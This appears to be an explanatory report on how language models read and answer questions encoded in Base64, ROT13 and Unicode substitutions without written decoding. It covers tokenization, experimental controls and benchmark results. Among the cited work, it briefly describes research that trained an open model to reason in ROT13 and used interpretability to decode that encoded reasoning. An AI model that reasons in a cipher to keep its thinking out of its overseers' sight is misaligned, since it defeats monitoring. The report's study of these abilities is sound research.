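# How language models answer encoded questions without writing out the decoding, and whether this shows understanding

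## Encoded questions and how a language model reads them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large amount of earlier text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. If a user rewrites a question in a simple code that leaves no word legible, several of these models can sometimes answer correctly without first writing out the plain text. Some also reply in the same code.

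In late 2023, the blogger David Noel Ng first tried asking a language model a question in Base64, a fixed and reversible way of rewriting text in other symbols. Ng sent only the encoded form of "What is the capital of France? Answer in Base64!", which is `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/IEFuc3dlciBpbiBCYXNlNjQh`. The model replied `VGhlIGNhcGl0YWwgb2YgRnJhbmNlIGlzIFBhcmlzLg==`, which decodes to "The capital of France is Paris."

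Florian Hartmann (2024) found much the same in *LLMs Understand Base64*. He gave ChatGPT and Gemini the Base64 forms of "What is 2 + 3?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" and got answers as good as those to the plain questions. But sometimes a model replied in Base64 unasked, only decoded the question, or refused to respond. In July 2023, before Ng and Hartmann's tests, Wei and colleagues gave models Base64 prompts and asked for replies in Base64, according to *Base64Bench* (2025), a test of how accurately models convert text into and out of Base64.

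### Two codes, worked by hand

*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the standard procedure for Base64. Computers store an English letter as one byte, which is eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and splits their 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can form 64 numbers, from 0 to 63, and a fixed table assigns each number a character: uppercase letters for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63.

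The first three letters of Ng's question go through the procedure like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three letters | W, h, a |
| The same as bytes | 01010111 01101000 01100001 |
| The same 24 bits in sixes | 010101 110110 100001 100001 |
| Each group as a number | 21, 54, 33, 33 |
| Each number as a character | V, 2, h, h |

"Wha" becomes "V2hh". The h appears twice by coincidence. The first h encodes the last four bits of the original "h" and the first two bits of "a", and the second encodes the remaining six bits of "a".

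Ng's question has 48 characters, which is a multiple of three. The answer has 31, so its final full stop is left over. The encoder pads the full stop's bits with zeros, writes them as two characters (`Lg`) and adds two equals signs to complete the group of four. The encoding is designed to carry arbitrary data through systems that accept only plain text characters. It uses no secret key, and Josefsson warns that it may hide a password from the eye but gives the password no real protection.

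ROT13 is simpler still. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and leaves spaces and punctuation alone. "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?" Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places.

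ROT13 substitutes one letter for another, so every "the" becomes "gur" and a word keeps its length and its neighbours. Base64 takes letters in groups of three and regroups their bits, so a word's coded spelling depends on where in a group it starts. In the answer in Ng's exchange, "France" happens to start at the beginning of a group and is encoded as `RnJhbmNl`. In the question, the F is the last letter of its group, and the word lies inside `BGcmFuY2U`. A word that starts in the middle of a group has a third form. Someone reading Base64 from a list of coded words would therefore need at least three entries for each word, and the characters at the word's edges would still change with the neighbouring text. *Base64Bench* cites this overlap between characters as the reason exact conversion is fairly complex for a language model.

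### How the text reaches the model

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, each of which has a number. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these chunks (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "Tokenization" splits into tokens 30,642 and 1,634, while " is", with the space before it, is token 318 (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). The model receives only these numbers, not letters or bits. The number 318 doesn't indicate that the token contains an i and an s, so a model has to learn whatever it knows about spelling from examples.

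Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. To build the tokenizer, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, makes that pair a new token, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The tokenizer then splits any new text into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so common strings end up as one token and rare ones stay in pieces. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is a single token, but "flugelhorn" needs four: fl, ug, el and horn. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, compared four widely used tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.2 to about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

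A tokenizer breaks coded text into short pieces, as it does a rare word like "flugelhorn". Zychlinski and Kainan took an English passage of 613 characters, which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits into 128 tokens, and shifted every letter by three places. The shifted passage took 294 tokens, so the average token shrank from nearly five characters to about two. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found a similar ratio with GPT-4's tokenizer. Across all their texts, the letter-shifted versions took 2.48 times as many tokens as the originals. The ratio for ROT13 is probably similar, since it differs from these ciphers only in the size of the shift.

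Tokenizers break Base64 text into fragments in the same way. Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in Base64 and measured characters per token with each of the four tokenizers. For each tokenizer, a single cut-off between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token separated the Base64 versions from the originals with at least 99.4 percent accuracy.

Where the tokenizer cuts the text matters as much as how many tokens it produces. Tokens in byte-pair encoding normally do not run across spaces, and the same word between two spaces always gets the same tokens. ROT13 keeps the spaces, so a model could in principle learn "gur" as it learns a word of a foreign language. Base64 encodes the spaces too, producing one unbroken string. The tokenizer cuts that string wherever its learned merges apply, which may not be at the end of a word or a four-character group, and a token can end partway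 through the bits of a letter. Maskey and colleagues regard this mismatch as a handicap in its own right, since ciphers mostly operate on characters or blocks, while language models learn mainly from words and pieces of words.

### Layers, hidden states and the forward pass

For each token number, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. Each layer lets every position draw in information from the positions before it, a step called attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the early layers, a hidden state reflects little besides its own token, but in later layers the hidden state at the last position can carry information from the entire question.

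In this report, the reading layers are the model's early layers, the middle layers are its central ones, and the writing layers are its late ones. These names refer only to position. Only experiments can show whether the early layers actually read a code.

After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one token. This run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats this process until the reply is complete.

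In the Paris example, the reply begins with `VGhl`, which encodes "The", and a model could write that without having worked out anything about France. The city's name starts with the group `IFBh`, which encodes a space followed by "Pa". Before writing that group, the model must have identified the city from the coded question and worked out how its coded spelling begins. If the model has not called a tool or written any reasoning beforehand, the only text it has to work from is the coded question and the few coded characters of its own reply, so any decoding takes place in the hidden states. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat them for a difficult character, so the decoding also has to fit within those layers.

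### Two stages of training

The layers use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and for a chat model it has two broad stages.

In pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and at each point has to predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure changes the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more probable. Nobody has to include a lesson on Base64 for the model to meet it. As Hartmann points out, web developers use Base64 all the time, for instance to embed images in pages, and many tutorials explain how it works. Where a page prints a sentence and then its encoded form, a model that can convert one into the other will predict the second better. Hartmann thinks that training favours the general rule because a rule is cheaper to learn than countless separate instances.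 (The post describes the task as filling in masked tokens. Chat models predict the next token instead, and the argument carries over with little change.)

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents. Given a coded question, such a model might well continue with more coded text, or with the next paragraph of an imaginary tutorial. In the second stage, instruction training, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually also on judgements of which replies are better, until it responds to what a user types rather than continuing it.

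Hartmann was less sure why a model answers the encoded question instead of just translating it. Hartmann's best guess in the post is that helpfulness training carries over. A model answers a question in French or German and translates it only on request, and perhaps it treats Base64 the same way. To give the Paris reply, the model would then need two separate things, the ability to read the code and the habit of answering what it reads. The failures Hartmann reported fit this division, because a model that decodes the question and stops there can read the code but has not applied the habit of answering on that occasion.

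### Why it came as a surprise

Hartmann found the behaviour puzzling because no step in how a model takes in text decodes Base64. The encoding turns each group of three characters into four different ones. Neither the tokenizer nor the table of vectors behind it reverses this, so the network must do extra work that isn't built into its design. Ng took the Paris reply as a clue to how the layers divide the work, and pursued that idea in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). *Base64Bench* describes how its developer was still surprised in October 2025. While composing an invented record of a programming session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written out the Base64 form of a long block of data, with no tool to compute it. The developer expected the string to decode to nonsense, if it decoded at all. It decoded to nearly the original text, with most of the errors in one long stretch of random characters.

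Memory alone might explain that pattern of errors, because ordinary phrases appear in Base64 on the web and random strings mostly do not. It might also explain correct answers to the questions about capitals. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" share their first 24 characters, so their Base64 forms share the first 32. A model that had seen that opening often enough would need only a few more characters to tell the two countries apart, and would not need to know how Base64 works.

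A correct answer about Paris could therefore come from memorised fragments, a general rule, or a mixture of the two. It also does not show whether the ability arose unplanned in pretraining or developers trained for it, or how the model's layers process the code to produce the answer. People disagree about whether a system that correctly answers an encoded question in code has understood the question, just as they do when the question is in plain English. The difference with an encoded question is that the model answers correctly without the familiar words in its input.

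## What counts as answering without decoding first

A model decodes a question implicitly if it answers correctly without anything outside its layers first recovering the plain text. A correct answer alone doesn't show this, because the model may have used a program to decode the question, decoded it in written reasoning, or restated it in plain text at the start of its reply. Other software may also have decoded the question before the model received it. In each case, the model answers a question already in plain text, as it usually does.

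Solving historical ciphers with AI, as people did in autumn 2026, is a different achievement from implicit decoding, which means applying a known rule without any written working. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The letter has two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model needed six hours. In that time a model can run through its layers an enormous number of times, write down a guess at the key, test it and try another. Church said that AI's main contribution to the work is persistence. The model also had to discover the cipher's rule, whereas the rules for Base64 and ROT13 are public and a model has probably met them many times in training.

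### Ruling out other explanations

Written reasoning is the easiest of these routes to overlook. Many current models reason in writing before they reply, and a chat service may show the user only a summary. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave several chat services a ROT13 message that asked whether the model understood the text and told it to call the writer Christopher if it did. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 replied "Yes, Christopher," and Sweigart concluded that even "instant" models can understand the cipher. But the service reported seven seconds of thinking before the reply, and ROT13 and Christopher already appeared in the visible part of that thinking. Without that record, the reply would look like implicit decoding.

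DeepSeek's instant model produced 21 seconds of visible reasoning, in which it decoded the message letter by letter. For P, the 16th letter, it added 13 to get 29, wrapped around the alphabet to 3, and wrote C. It wrote out the whole decoded sentence before working out a reply. The displayed reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro also contained the full decoded message. All three models answered correctly after decoding explicitly. To test implicit decoding, an experimenter has to turn reasoning off or use a model with no separate reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o.

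Tools are simpler to exclude. A model that can run code can decode a Base64 string exactly with a one-line program. The experimenter can prevent this by using the model through the company's API instead of its chat application and offering no tools.

Even with no tools and no reasoning stage, a model can begin its reply with "This is ROT13 for 'What is the capital of France?'" and then answer. Every later forward pass can read that sentence as if the user had typed it. Testers can prevent this by asking for the answer alone and rejecting replies that contain anything more. Requiring a bare answer is also stricter than accepting a full sentence in code. For example, the first 32 characters of the Base64 reply that Ng received encode "The capital of France is". The exchange still fits the definition because those characters contain no plain text, but writing them gave the model extra forward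 passes before it had to produce the city.

Some sceptics suspect that the company's software recognises Base64, decodes it and passes on the plain text, so the model never sees the code. Companies do run filters on users' messages. In Sweigart's trial, Anthropic's safety filters paused the chat with Claude Opus 4.6, but they blocked the message, and there is no sign that they decoded anything. The surest way to rule out a decoding filter is to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on one's own computer, because the experimenter then controls all the software between the typed question and the network.

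With a closed model, researchers can't directly check whether a separate program decodes the question first, but the model's mistakes provide indirect evidence. Such a program would recover a valid Base64 string exactly, so a model that misreads the question probably received the encoded text. Testing a newly invented code also helps, because a program built for Base64 would not recognise it.

The best experiment therefore runs an open-weight model on a local machine, with tools and reasoning turned off, and accepts only the answer, with no other text. The trials in *LLMs Understand Base64* used ChatGPT and Gemini. They show that these services could answer encoded questions, but they can't rule out every way the services might have decoded the questions first, such as with a tool or in hidden reasoning.

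### Three different tasks

People who report that a model "understands" a code may have tested any of three tasks. The table shows an example of each, using the user message `Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?`, which is ROT13 for "What is the capital of France?"

| Task | Correct reply | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | What is the capital of France? | Read the code |
| Answering in plain text | Paris | Read the code and know the answer |
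| Answering in code | `Cnevf` | Read the code, know the answer and write the code |

A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Some of the odd replies in *LLMs Understand Base64* come from a model doing a different task from the one the user wanted.

Transcribing also lets the model spread the decoding over many forward passes. It needs to decode only a few characters in each pass, and it can look back at the words it has already decoded. A model that answers directly must decode the relevant parts of the question in its hidden states before it writes the first word of the answer. This difference is one likely reason models often translate a code better than they reason in it.

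### How accurate should a direct answer be?

Suppose a model first decodes the question internally and then answers it, just as it would answer a plain question. If the two steps succeed or fail independently, the expected accuracy is the product of their separate accuracies:

expected accuracy = decoding accuracy × accuracy on plain questions

A model that decodes 95 percent of questions correctly and answers 90 percent of plain questions correctly should then answer 85.5 percent of encoded questions correctly (0.95 × 0.90). If it must also encode its answers, and does so correctly 95 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 81 percent. An experimenter can measure each accuracy separately and compare their product with the model's actual score.

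The steps may not be independent. A question with rare names may be harder both to decode and to answer, and then the two kinds of error fall on the same questions. In the example, the best possible score is 90 percent, when the model also can't answer any of the questions it fails to decode. The worst is 85 percent, when the errors never coincide and the model loses 5 percent of the questions to decoding and another 10 percent to answering. In general, the score is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100 percent, and at most the smaller of the two.

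A model with these accuracies that answered only 60 percent of encoded questions would therefore be making errors that neither step explains. Perhaps the decoded question forms in such a late layer that too few layers remain to work out the answer. The comparison is much less informative for weaker models. If a model decodes 60 percent of questions and answers 70 percent of plain ones, the product is 42 percent, but any score from 30 to 60 percent is compatible with decoding and then answering at those rates.

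A score can also be higher than the calculated one, and one reason is guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model will still get about half of those it hasn't decoded right, which raises the expected score in the first example from 85.5 to 88 percent.

Strict marking of the decoding step has a similar effect. *Base64Bench*, where the best model scored 75.9 percent without reasoning or tools, counts only perfect conversions as correct. But a model that decodes "France" as "Frence" can still name Paris as the capital. For this comparison, a better rule would accept any decoding whose errors don't change the answer.

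A model's accuracy at transcribing encoded text is an imperfect measure of how well it decodes internally, because writing the text out gives it extra room to work. If its direct answers are less accurate than its transcribing would predict, it may be decoding less accurately when it can't write anything down, or it may be decoding well and then reasoning badly. We can't tell which from the score alone.

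### A birth year in Base64

Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, published nearly 100 tests taken from his own conversations with language models. In one test, he tells the model in plain English to read a Base64 string, think about the answer and type just the answer in Base64. The string decodes to "What is one year after when President george washington born?" Washington was born in 1732, so the correct reply is 1733 in Base64.

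A short program decodes the reply and looks for "1733" in the result. A reply that restates the question or explains the answer in English causes a decoding error and fails. The prompt names Base64, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise the code unaided, but the model still has to read the question, recall a date, add one and write the result in Base64.

A later set of results includes models from early 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed their only attempt, and OpenAI's o3-mini passed both of its attempts. All three reason before replying, so they may have decoded the question explicitly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning, also passed twice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which have no separate reasoning stage, both failed all five attempts. These results cover one question and very few attempts, but they are a reason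 not to generalise from the Paris example.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores because the errors occur in different places. One model produced 1733 twice and 1773 three times, usually with stray characters after the year. In Base64 the two years are `MTczMw==` and `MTc3Mw==`, which differ in one character. The model had probably worked out the right year each time and sometimes miswrote it. The checking program allowed stray characters, and it passed one reply with a long run of garbled text after the year.

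Another model replied with correctly encoded but wrong years, giving 1994 and 1789 once each and 1962 three times. Washington became president in 1789, so the model may have read his name but missed the rest of the question. The other two years have no obvious connection with him. A third model wrote valid Base64, but it decoded to nonsense such as "Helpful them," which gave little sign that the model had read the question.

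A fourth model mostly returned garbled copies of the question, such as "Whather is after where george washing to born?" Once it reproduced the coded question exactly, which requires only copying.

A fifth model did not follow the instruction to give just the answer and offered to explain the encoded string. Its five attempts produced five different questions, all wrong. Four were about Base64, and the other was "How many letters are in the English alphabet?" The model answered 26 and gave the encoded form as `MWY=`, which decodes to "1f". The prompt cannot have passed through a decoding filter, because the filter would have supplied the real question. The model seems to have generated plausible questions from the only topic it could read in the prompt.

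### Instructions in Byzantine musical symbols

Erziev (2025) found in *À la recherche du sens perdu* that GPT-4o could understand English text in which each letter was replaced with a different symbol from Byzantine church music. The code uses Unicode, the international list that gives every character a number. Unicode's numbers can be divided into blocks of 256, and the code swaps each English character for the one at the same place in the Byzantine block. The letter "a", for example, has the number 97, so its replacement is 97 places after the start of that block.

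The same rule works with thousands of other blocks. Erziev built 4,342 such encodings and used each to write the instruction "say abracadabra". Each model received the coded instruction once by itself and once with the unencoded word "decipher" in front. Some models received fewer encodings because of cost and usage limits. An automatic check counted a reply as a success if it contained any word within three single-letter changes of "abracadabra".

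| Model | Encodings tried | Understood alone | Understood with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 (2.1%) | 449 (10.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 (0.6%) | 29 (2.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 (0.6%) | 41 (0.9%) |
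| Phi-3.5 mini | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

These rates cover the whole collection of encodings, while the Byzantine example is a single success. GPT-4o, the model in that example, understood only about one in a hundred of the encodings it tried. The models also succeeded with different encodings. When they received the instruction alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had only 65 successful encodings in common.

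One weakness of the check as a measure of implicit decoding is that a model could pass by decoding the instruction aloud without following it, for example by replying "This says 'say abracadabra'". The counts therefore mix transcribing with answering. The word "decipher" encourages such replies, so the larger numbers in the last column are mainly evidence about reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on about a thousand more encodings with the hint. It could apparently read many of these strings but didn't treat them as encoded text until the prompt told it to.

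Erziev's proposed explanation concerns the bytes behind the symbols. Computers usually store Unicode text in a format called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. The word "say" looks like this in the two forms, with each byte written as an ordinary number:

| Letter | Bytes in plain text | Bytes as a Byzantine symbol |
|---|---|---|
| s | 115 | 240, 157, 129, 179 |
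| a | 97 | 240, 157, 129, 161 |
| y | 121 | 240, 157, 129, 185 |

The first three bytes of each rare symbol never change, and the last is the original letter's byte plus 64. If the tokenizer splits these symbols into single bytes, the model receives something close to a Caesar cipher with the same filler before every letter. Language models can read text with fillers, such as "a!b!r!a!c!a!d!a". Erziev suggests that a model discards the filler, guesses the shift and arrives at the same concept as it would from plain English.

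Erziev calls this idea "pure speculation" and could not test it, because the effect is strongest in closed models, whose weights and sometimes tokenizers are not public. It does fit the result of one further experiment, in which Erziev moved the letter's bits to the other end of the character's number. This broke up the pattern of a fixed filler followed by a shifted letter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was then only 0.9 percent.

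But the pattern can't be the whole explanation. Letters follow it in all 4,342 original encodings, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood fewer than a third of them, even with the hint. The tokenizer may hide the pattern in some blocks by merging bytes into larger tokens. Erziev also doubts that tokenization alone is enough.

### Open models that could not write ROT13

Models can fail to write encoded text even when the question is in plain English. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, wanted an open-weight model that could reason in ROT13. They tried Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with questions as easy as "What is the capital of Hawaii?" Some prompts included a table of letter pairs and a worked example that answered a question about France with "Cnevf" ("Paris"). None of the four models produced legible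 ROT13. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, responded correctly.

The questions in these trials were in plain English, so the trials tested only whether the four open models could answer in ROT13, not whether they could read a question in it. The results also don't show that such models are incapable of writing ROT13. Fang and Marks later trained another open model, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, on about 85,500 examples with the reasoning converted to ROT13. After that, it could reason in the cipher, and it usually named the right people and states in its reasoning.

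Claude 3.5 Haiku was also one of the two models that failed all five attempts at the Washington question. It could write an answer in ROT13 to a plain question, but it could not read a question in Base64, work out a year and write that year in Base64. Success with one code, or with one of the three tasks, is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed with the others.

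## Memorised fragments or a general rule

Models may give such uneven results because they have memorised the coded forms of particular words and phrases without learning how the popular codes work. On this memory hypothesis, they can read only messages made up of those words and phrases, so they should fail on text that rarely appears in code on the web. The rule hypothesis is that they have learned a procedure that works for any text in the code, even text nobody has encoded before, so the content of the message shouldn't matter.

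A model may also combine memory with a general rule. It might have memorised common phrases and decode the rest by rule, or apply a rule unreliably and fill the gaps with likely English text. It might also have a rule for ROT13 that does not work for a shift of 12.

### How much would a model have to memorise?

Base64 encodes each block of three bytes separately, so a model could read a sentence it had never seen in code by recognising its blocks. Lower-case English with spaces uses 27 characters, which gives at most 27³ = 19,683 blocks. Many of these, such as "qzx", hardly ever occur. The number grows quickly with the range of characters:

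| Characters in the text | Number | Possible blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters and the space | 27 | 19,683 |
| Letters of both cases and digits | 62 | 238,328 |
| All the characters on an English keyboard | 95 | 857,375 |
| All byte values | 256 | 16,777,216 |

Language models memorise tables as large as the smallest of these. For example, they memorise how their tokens are spelled, and Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 tokens. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 percent of them correctly, and GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent.

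Memorising whole words is less useful. Like "France" in Ng's exchange, "Paris" is encoded differently depending on where in a block it starts:

| Text | Blocks of plain text | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | "Par", "is" | `UGFyaXM=` |
| " Paris", with a space before it | " Pa", "ris" | `IFBhcmlz` |
| "a Paris" | "a P", "ari", "s" | `YSBQYXJpcw==` |

The three coded forms have no block in common. A complete table of blocks covers all three, but the model must also track where each block starts. This in effect means counting characters in fours, although the model's tokens may end in the middle of a block. If the count is off by one character, the model will decode everything that follows incorrectly.

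An even smaller table would decode any text. Each of the three bytes in a block depends on two neighbouring characters of the code. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs and three positions, so 12,288 entries are enough. A model with this table would have a general rule for Base64, even though it had memorised every entry. ROT13 needs only 26 entries. The two hypotheses therefore differ mainly in the size of the memorised pieces and in whether those pieces can be combined to read new text.

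### Base64Bench and random strings

Random strings are the best test of whether a model has memorised fragments or learned a general rule. A model can't have memorised a long string that a program has just generated, and it can't predict the next character from the earlier ones.

*Base64Bench* includes many such strings. It has 34 types of text with 50 samples of each, and models must both encode and decode every sample, which makes 3,400 tasks. The easy types include common words, error messages and web addresses. The hard ones include fake access keys and strings of up to about 3,200 random characters. The models had no tools, did no separate reasoning and had to output only the converted string. GPT-5's reasoning can't be switched off completely through the API, so it ran at the minimal setting, and the developer saw no sign that it reasoned. Three Claude models are missing from the results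 because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 75.9 percent of the samples perfectly, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7 percent and GPT-5 65.8 percent. Many of the failures were near misses. The benchmark also measures similarity by how many single-character changes would correct an answer. If answers that are at least 95 percent similar count as correct, which allows about six errors in 130 characters, the two Claude models score 91.6 and 89.7 percent. These scores may be slightly too low, because an encoded answer that can't be decoded scores zero even if only a few characters are wrong.

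These averages include ordinary phrases, which a model might have memorised. The results for strings of about 130 random characters are more telling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58 percent of them perfectly and encoded 42 percent perfectly. A string of that length has 44 blocks. If the model decodes each block correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

*p*⁴⁴ = 0.58, so *p* ≈ 0.988

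The model therefore decoded about 98.8 percent of blocks correctly. The same calculation for encoding gives 98.0 percent. A model that had memorised 95 percent of all possible blocks and failed on the rest would decode only about one string in ten without error.

With 50 strings of each type, 58 percent is only 29 successes, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even a rate of 44 percent would require more than 98 percent accuracy per block. The assumption that errors are independent is less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decoded one imitation private key of about 1,700 characters perfectly, which should happen less than once in a thousand attempts if errors were independent and accuracy were 98.8 percent per block. Perhaps errors cluster, so that some strings have many and others none, or perhaps parts of the key were easier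 to decode than random text.

The results for random strings rule out memorised words and phrases as the whole explanation for the best models, but they don't rule out a very large table of blocks. To succeed with such a table, a model would have to learn nearly all of several hundred thousand blocks separately, including many that rarely occur in any text. The table of character pairs gives the same results with 12,288 entries. Hartmann's argument that a rule is easier to learn than separate instances applies here, so a rule is the more likely explanation.

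Smaller models had a different pattern of success. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, could encode some common words but no random strings, and other small models also did better with familiar text than with random characters. This is what memory predicts, so two models that both answer the Paris question may do so in different ways. (Whether the difference between small and large models makes the ability emergent is a separate question.)

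All of these tasks involve transcription, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can answer encoded questions directly. Still, the model never writes out bits or other working, so it converts each piece in its hidden states.

### Why GPT-4 could undo a shift of three but not two

Shift ciphers offer another way to test whether a model has memorised fragments or learned a general rule. All 25 possible shifts use the same procedure, but some are much more common on the web than others. People often use ROT13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of three is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one is the obvious example for a tutorial. McCoy and colleagues counted the shifts in a large collection of web text and found that these three were the most common. ROT13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of two.

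They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 ordinary news sentences in each of the 25 ciphers. The prompt named the shift and included one example, but didn't ask for written working. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences perfectly with a shift of one, 76 percent with a shift of three and about half with ROT13. It decoded only 2 percent with a shift of two and less than 3 percent with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent of the ROT13 sentences and none of the others.

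In 2023, GPT-4 had no general rule for shift ciphers that it could apply without writing out the steps. With such a rule, a shift of two would have been no harder than a shift of three. It may still have had a separate table for each of the three common shifts, and each table would be a general rule for its own shift.

To test how much the content matters, the same study used three kinds of ROT13 sentences. Some were ordinary news sentences. Others had words replaced with unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The rest were these unlikely sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones, whereas an exact rule would have worked equally well on both.

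GPT-4's mistakes usually made the text more likely than the correct answer. For example, it changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". When it couldn't read the cipher at all, it often produced a familiar quotation. It decoded one sentence with a shift of ten as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

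McCoy and colleagues explain this pattern with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a plain text, given the code, to two other quantities:

P(plain text | code) ∝ P(code | plain text) × P(plain text)

The first factor on the right is how well the text fits the code, and the second is how likely the text was before anyone saw the code. If a model reads ROT13 perfectly, the first factor is zero for every text but one, so it doesn't matter how likely the others are in English. A model that is unsure of some letters has several candidates left, and the second factor can determine which is most likely.

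Suppose a model reads the coded word `bjy`, which fits "owl" nine times as well as "own". If "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their", the model will favour "own" by about 111 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) The argument holds as long as the model's errors follow this pattern, even if the model doesn't perform the calculation.

Accuracy would drop on unlikely text whether the model had memorised fragments or combined an unreliable rule with a good sense of English, so the drop does not prove memorisation. Either kind of model would also do well on a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which is easy to complete from a few legible letters. The 13 percent accuracy is better than it looks, because in a sentence of 50 letters it corresponds to about 96 percent accuracy per letter if the errors are independent. But shuffled sentences still consist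 of real words, so the model could have memorised the coded form of each word.

### Four strategies and what they predict

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used single words to separate these possibilities. Their test words had seven letters and ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They considered four strategies, each of which predicts a different pattern of results:

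| Strategy | What the model does | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Uses only the ciphers it met in training | High for ROT13, low for rare shifts |
| Symbolic reasoning | Applies an exact rule | Perfect for every shift and word |
| Noisy reasoning | Applies a rule but sometimes makes a mistake in a step | Lower when decoding takes more steps |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Favours likely answers | Higher for common words |

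Decoding a shift of *n* takes *n* steps back through the alphabet or 26 − *n* steps forward, whichever is fewer. A shift of 25 takes one step, and ROT13 takes 13, more than any other shift. Noisy reasoning alone would therefore make ROT13 the hardest shift to decode.

Without written working, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When prompted to write out the decoding letter by letter, it averaged 32 percent, and the results had features of three of the strategies. Accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, as expected from noisy reasoning, and was higher for common words than for nonsense. It also rose sharply at ROT13, the cipher with the most steps, and the natural explanation is memorisation. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

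GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the difficulty. But when Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same steps and write an asterisk in place of each letter, it was only about as accurate as with no steps at all. This suggests that, at least in 2024, GPT-4 could apply a general shift rule only when it wrote out the letters.

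GPT-4 seems to have handled ROT13 differently. It gave the right answer for 70 of 100 common words in ROT13, even though the letters it had written out contained a mistake in 55 of those 70 cases. It may sometimes have corrected itself by guessing a likely English word, but that can't explain its results with nonsense words. Among 100 nonsense words, it recovered from its own written mistakes 19 times in ROT13, but only once with a shift of four.

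Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for ROT13 the model has a second, memorised route that goes directly from the coded word to the answer. If so, the memorised pieces must be smaller than words, perhaps letters or short groups of letters, because the model is unlikely to have seen the coded form of "xcbrouw" before. A table of single letters would be a general rule for ROT13 in the sense used above, though GPT-4 evidently applied it unreliably.

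### What written reasoning changes

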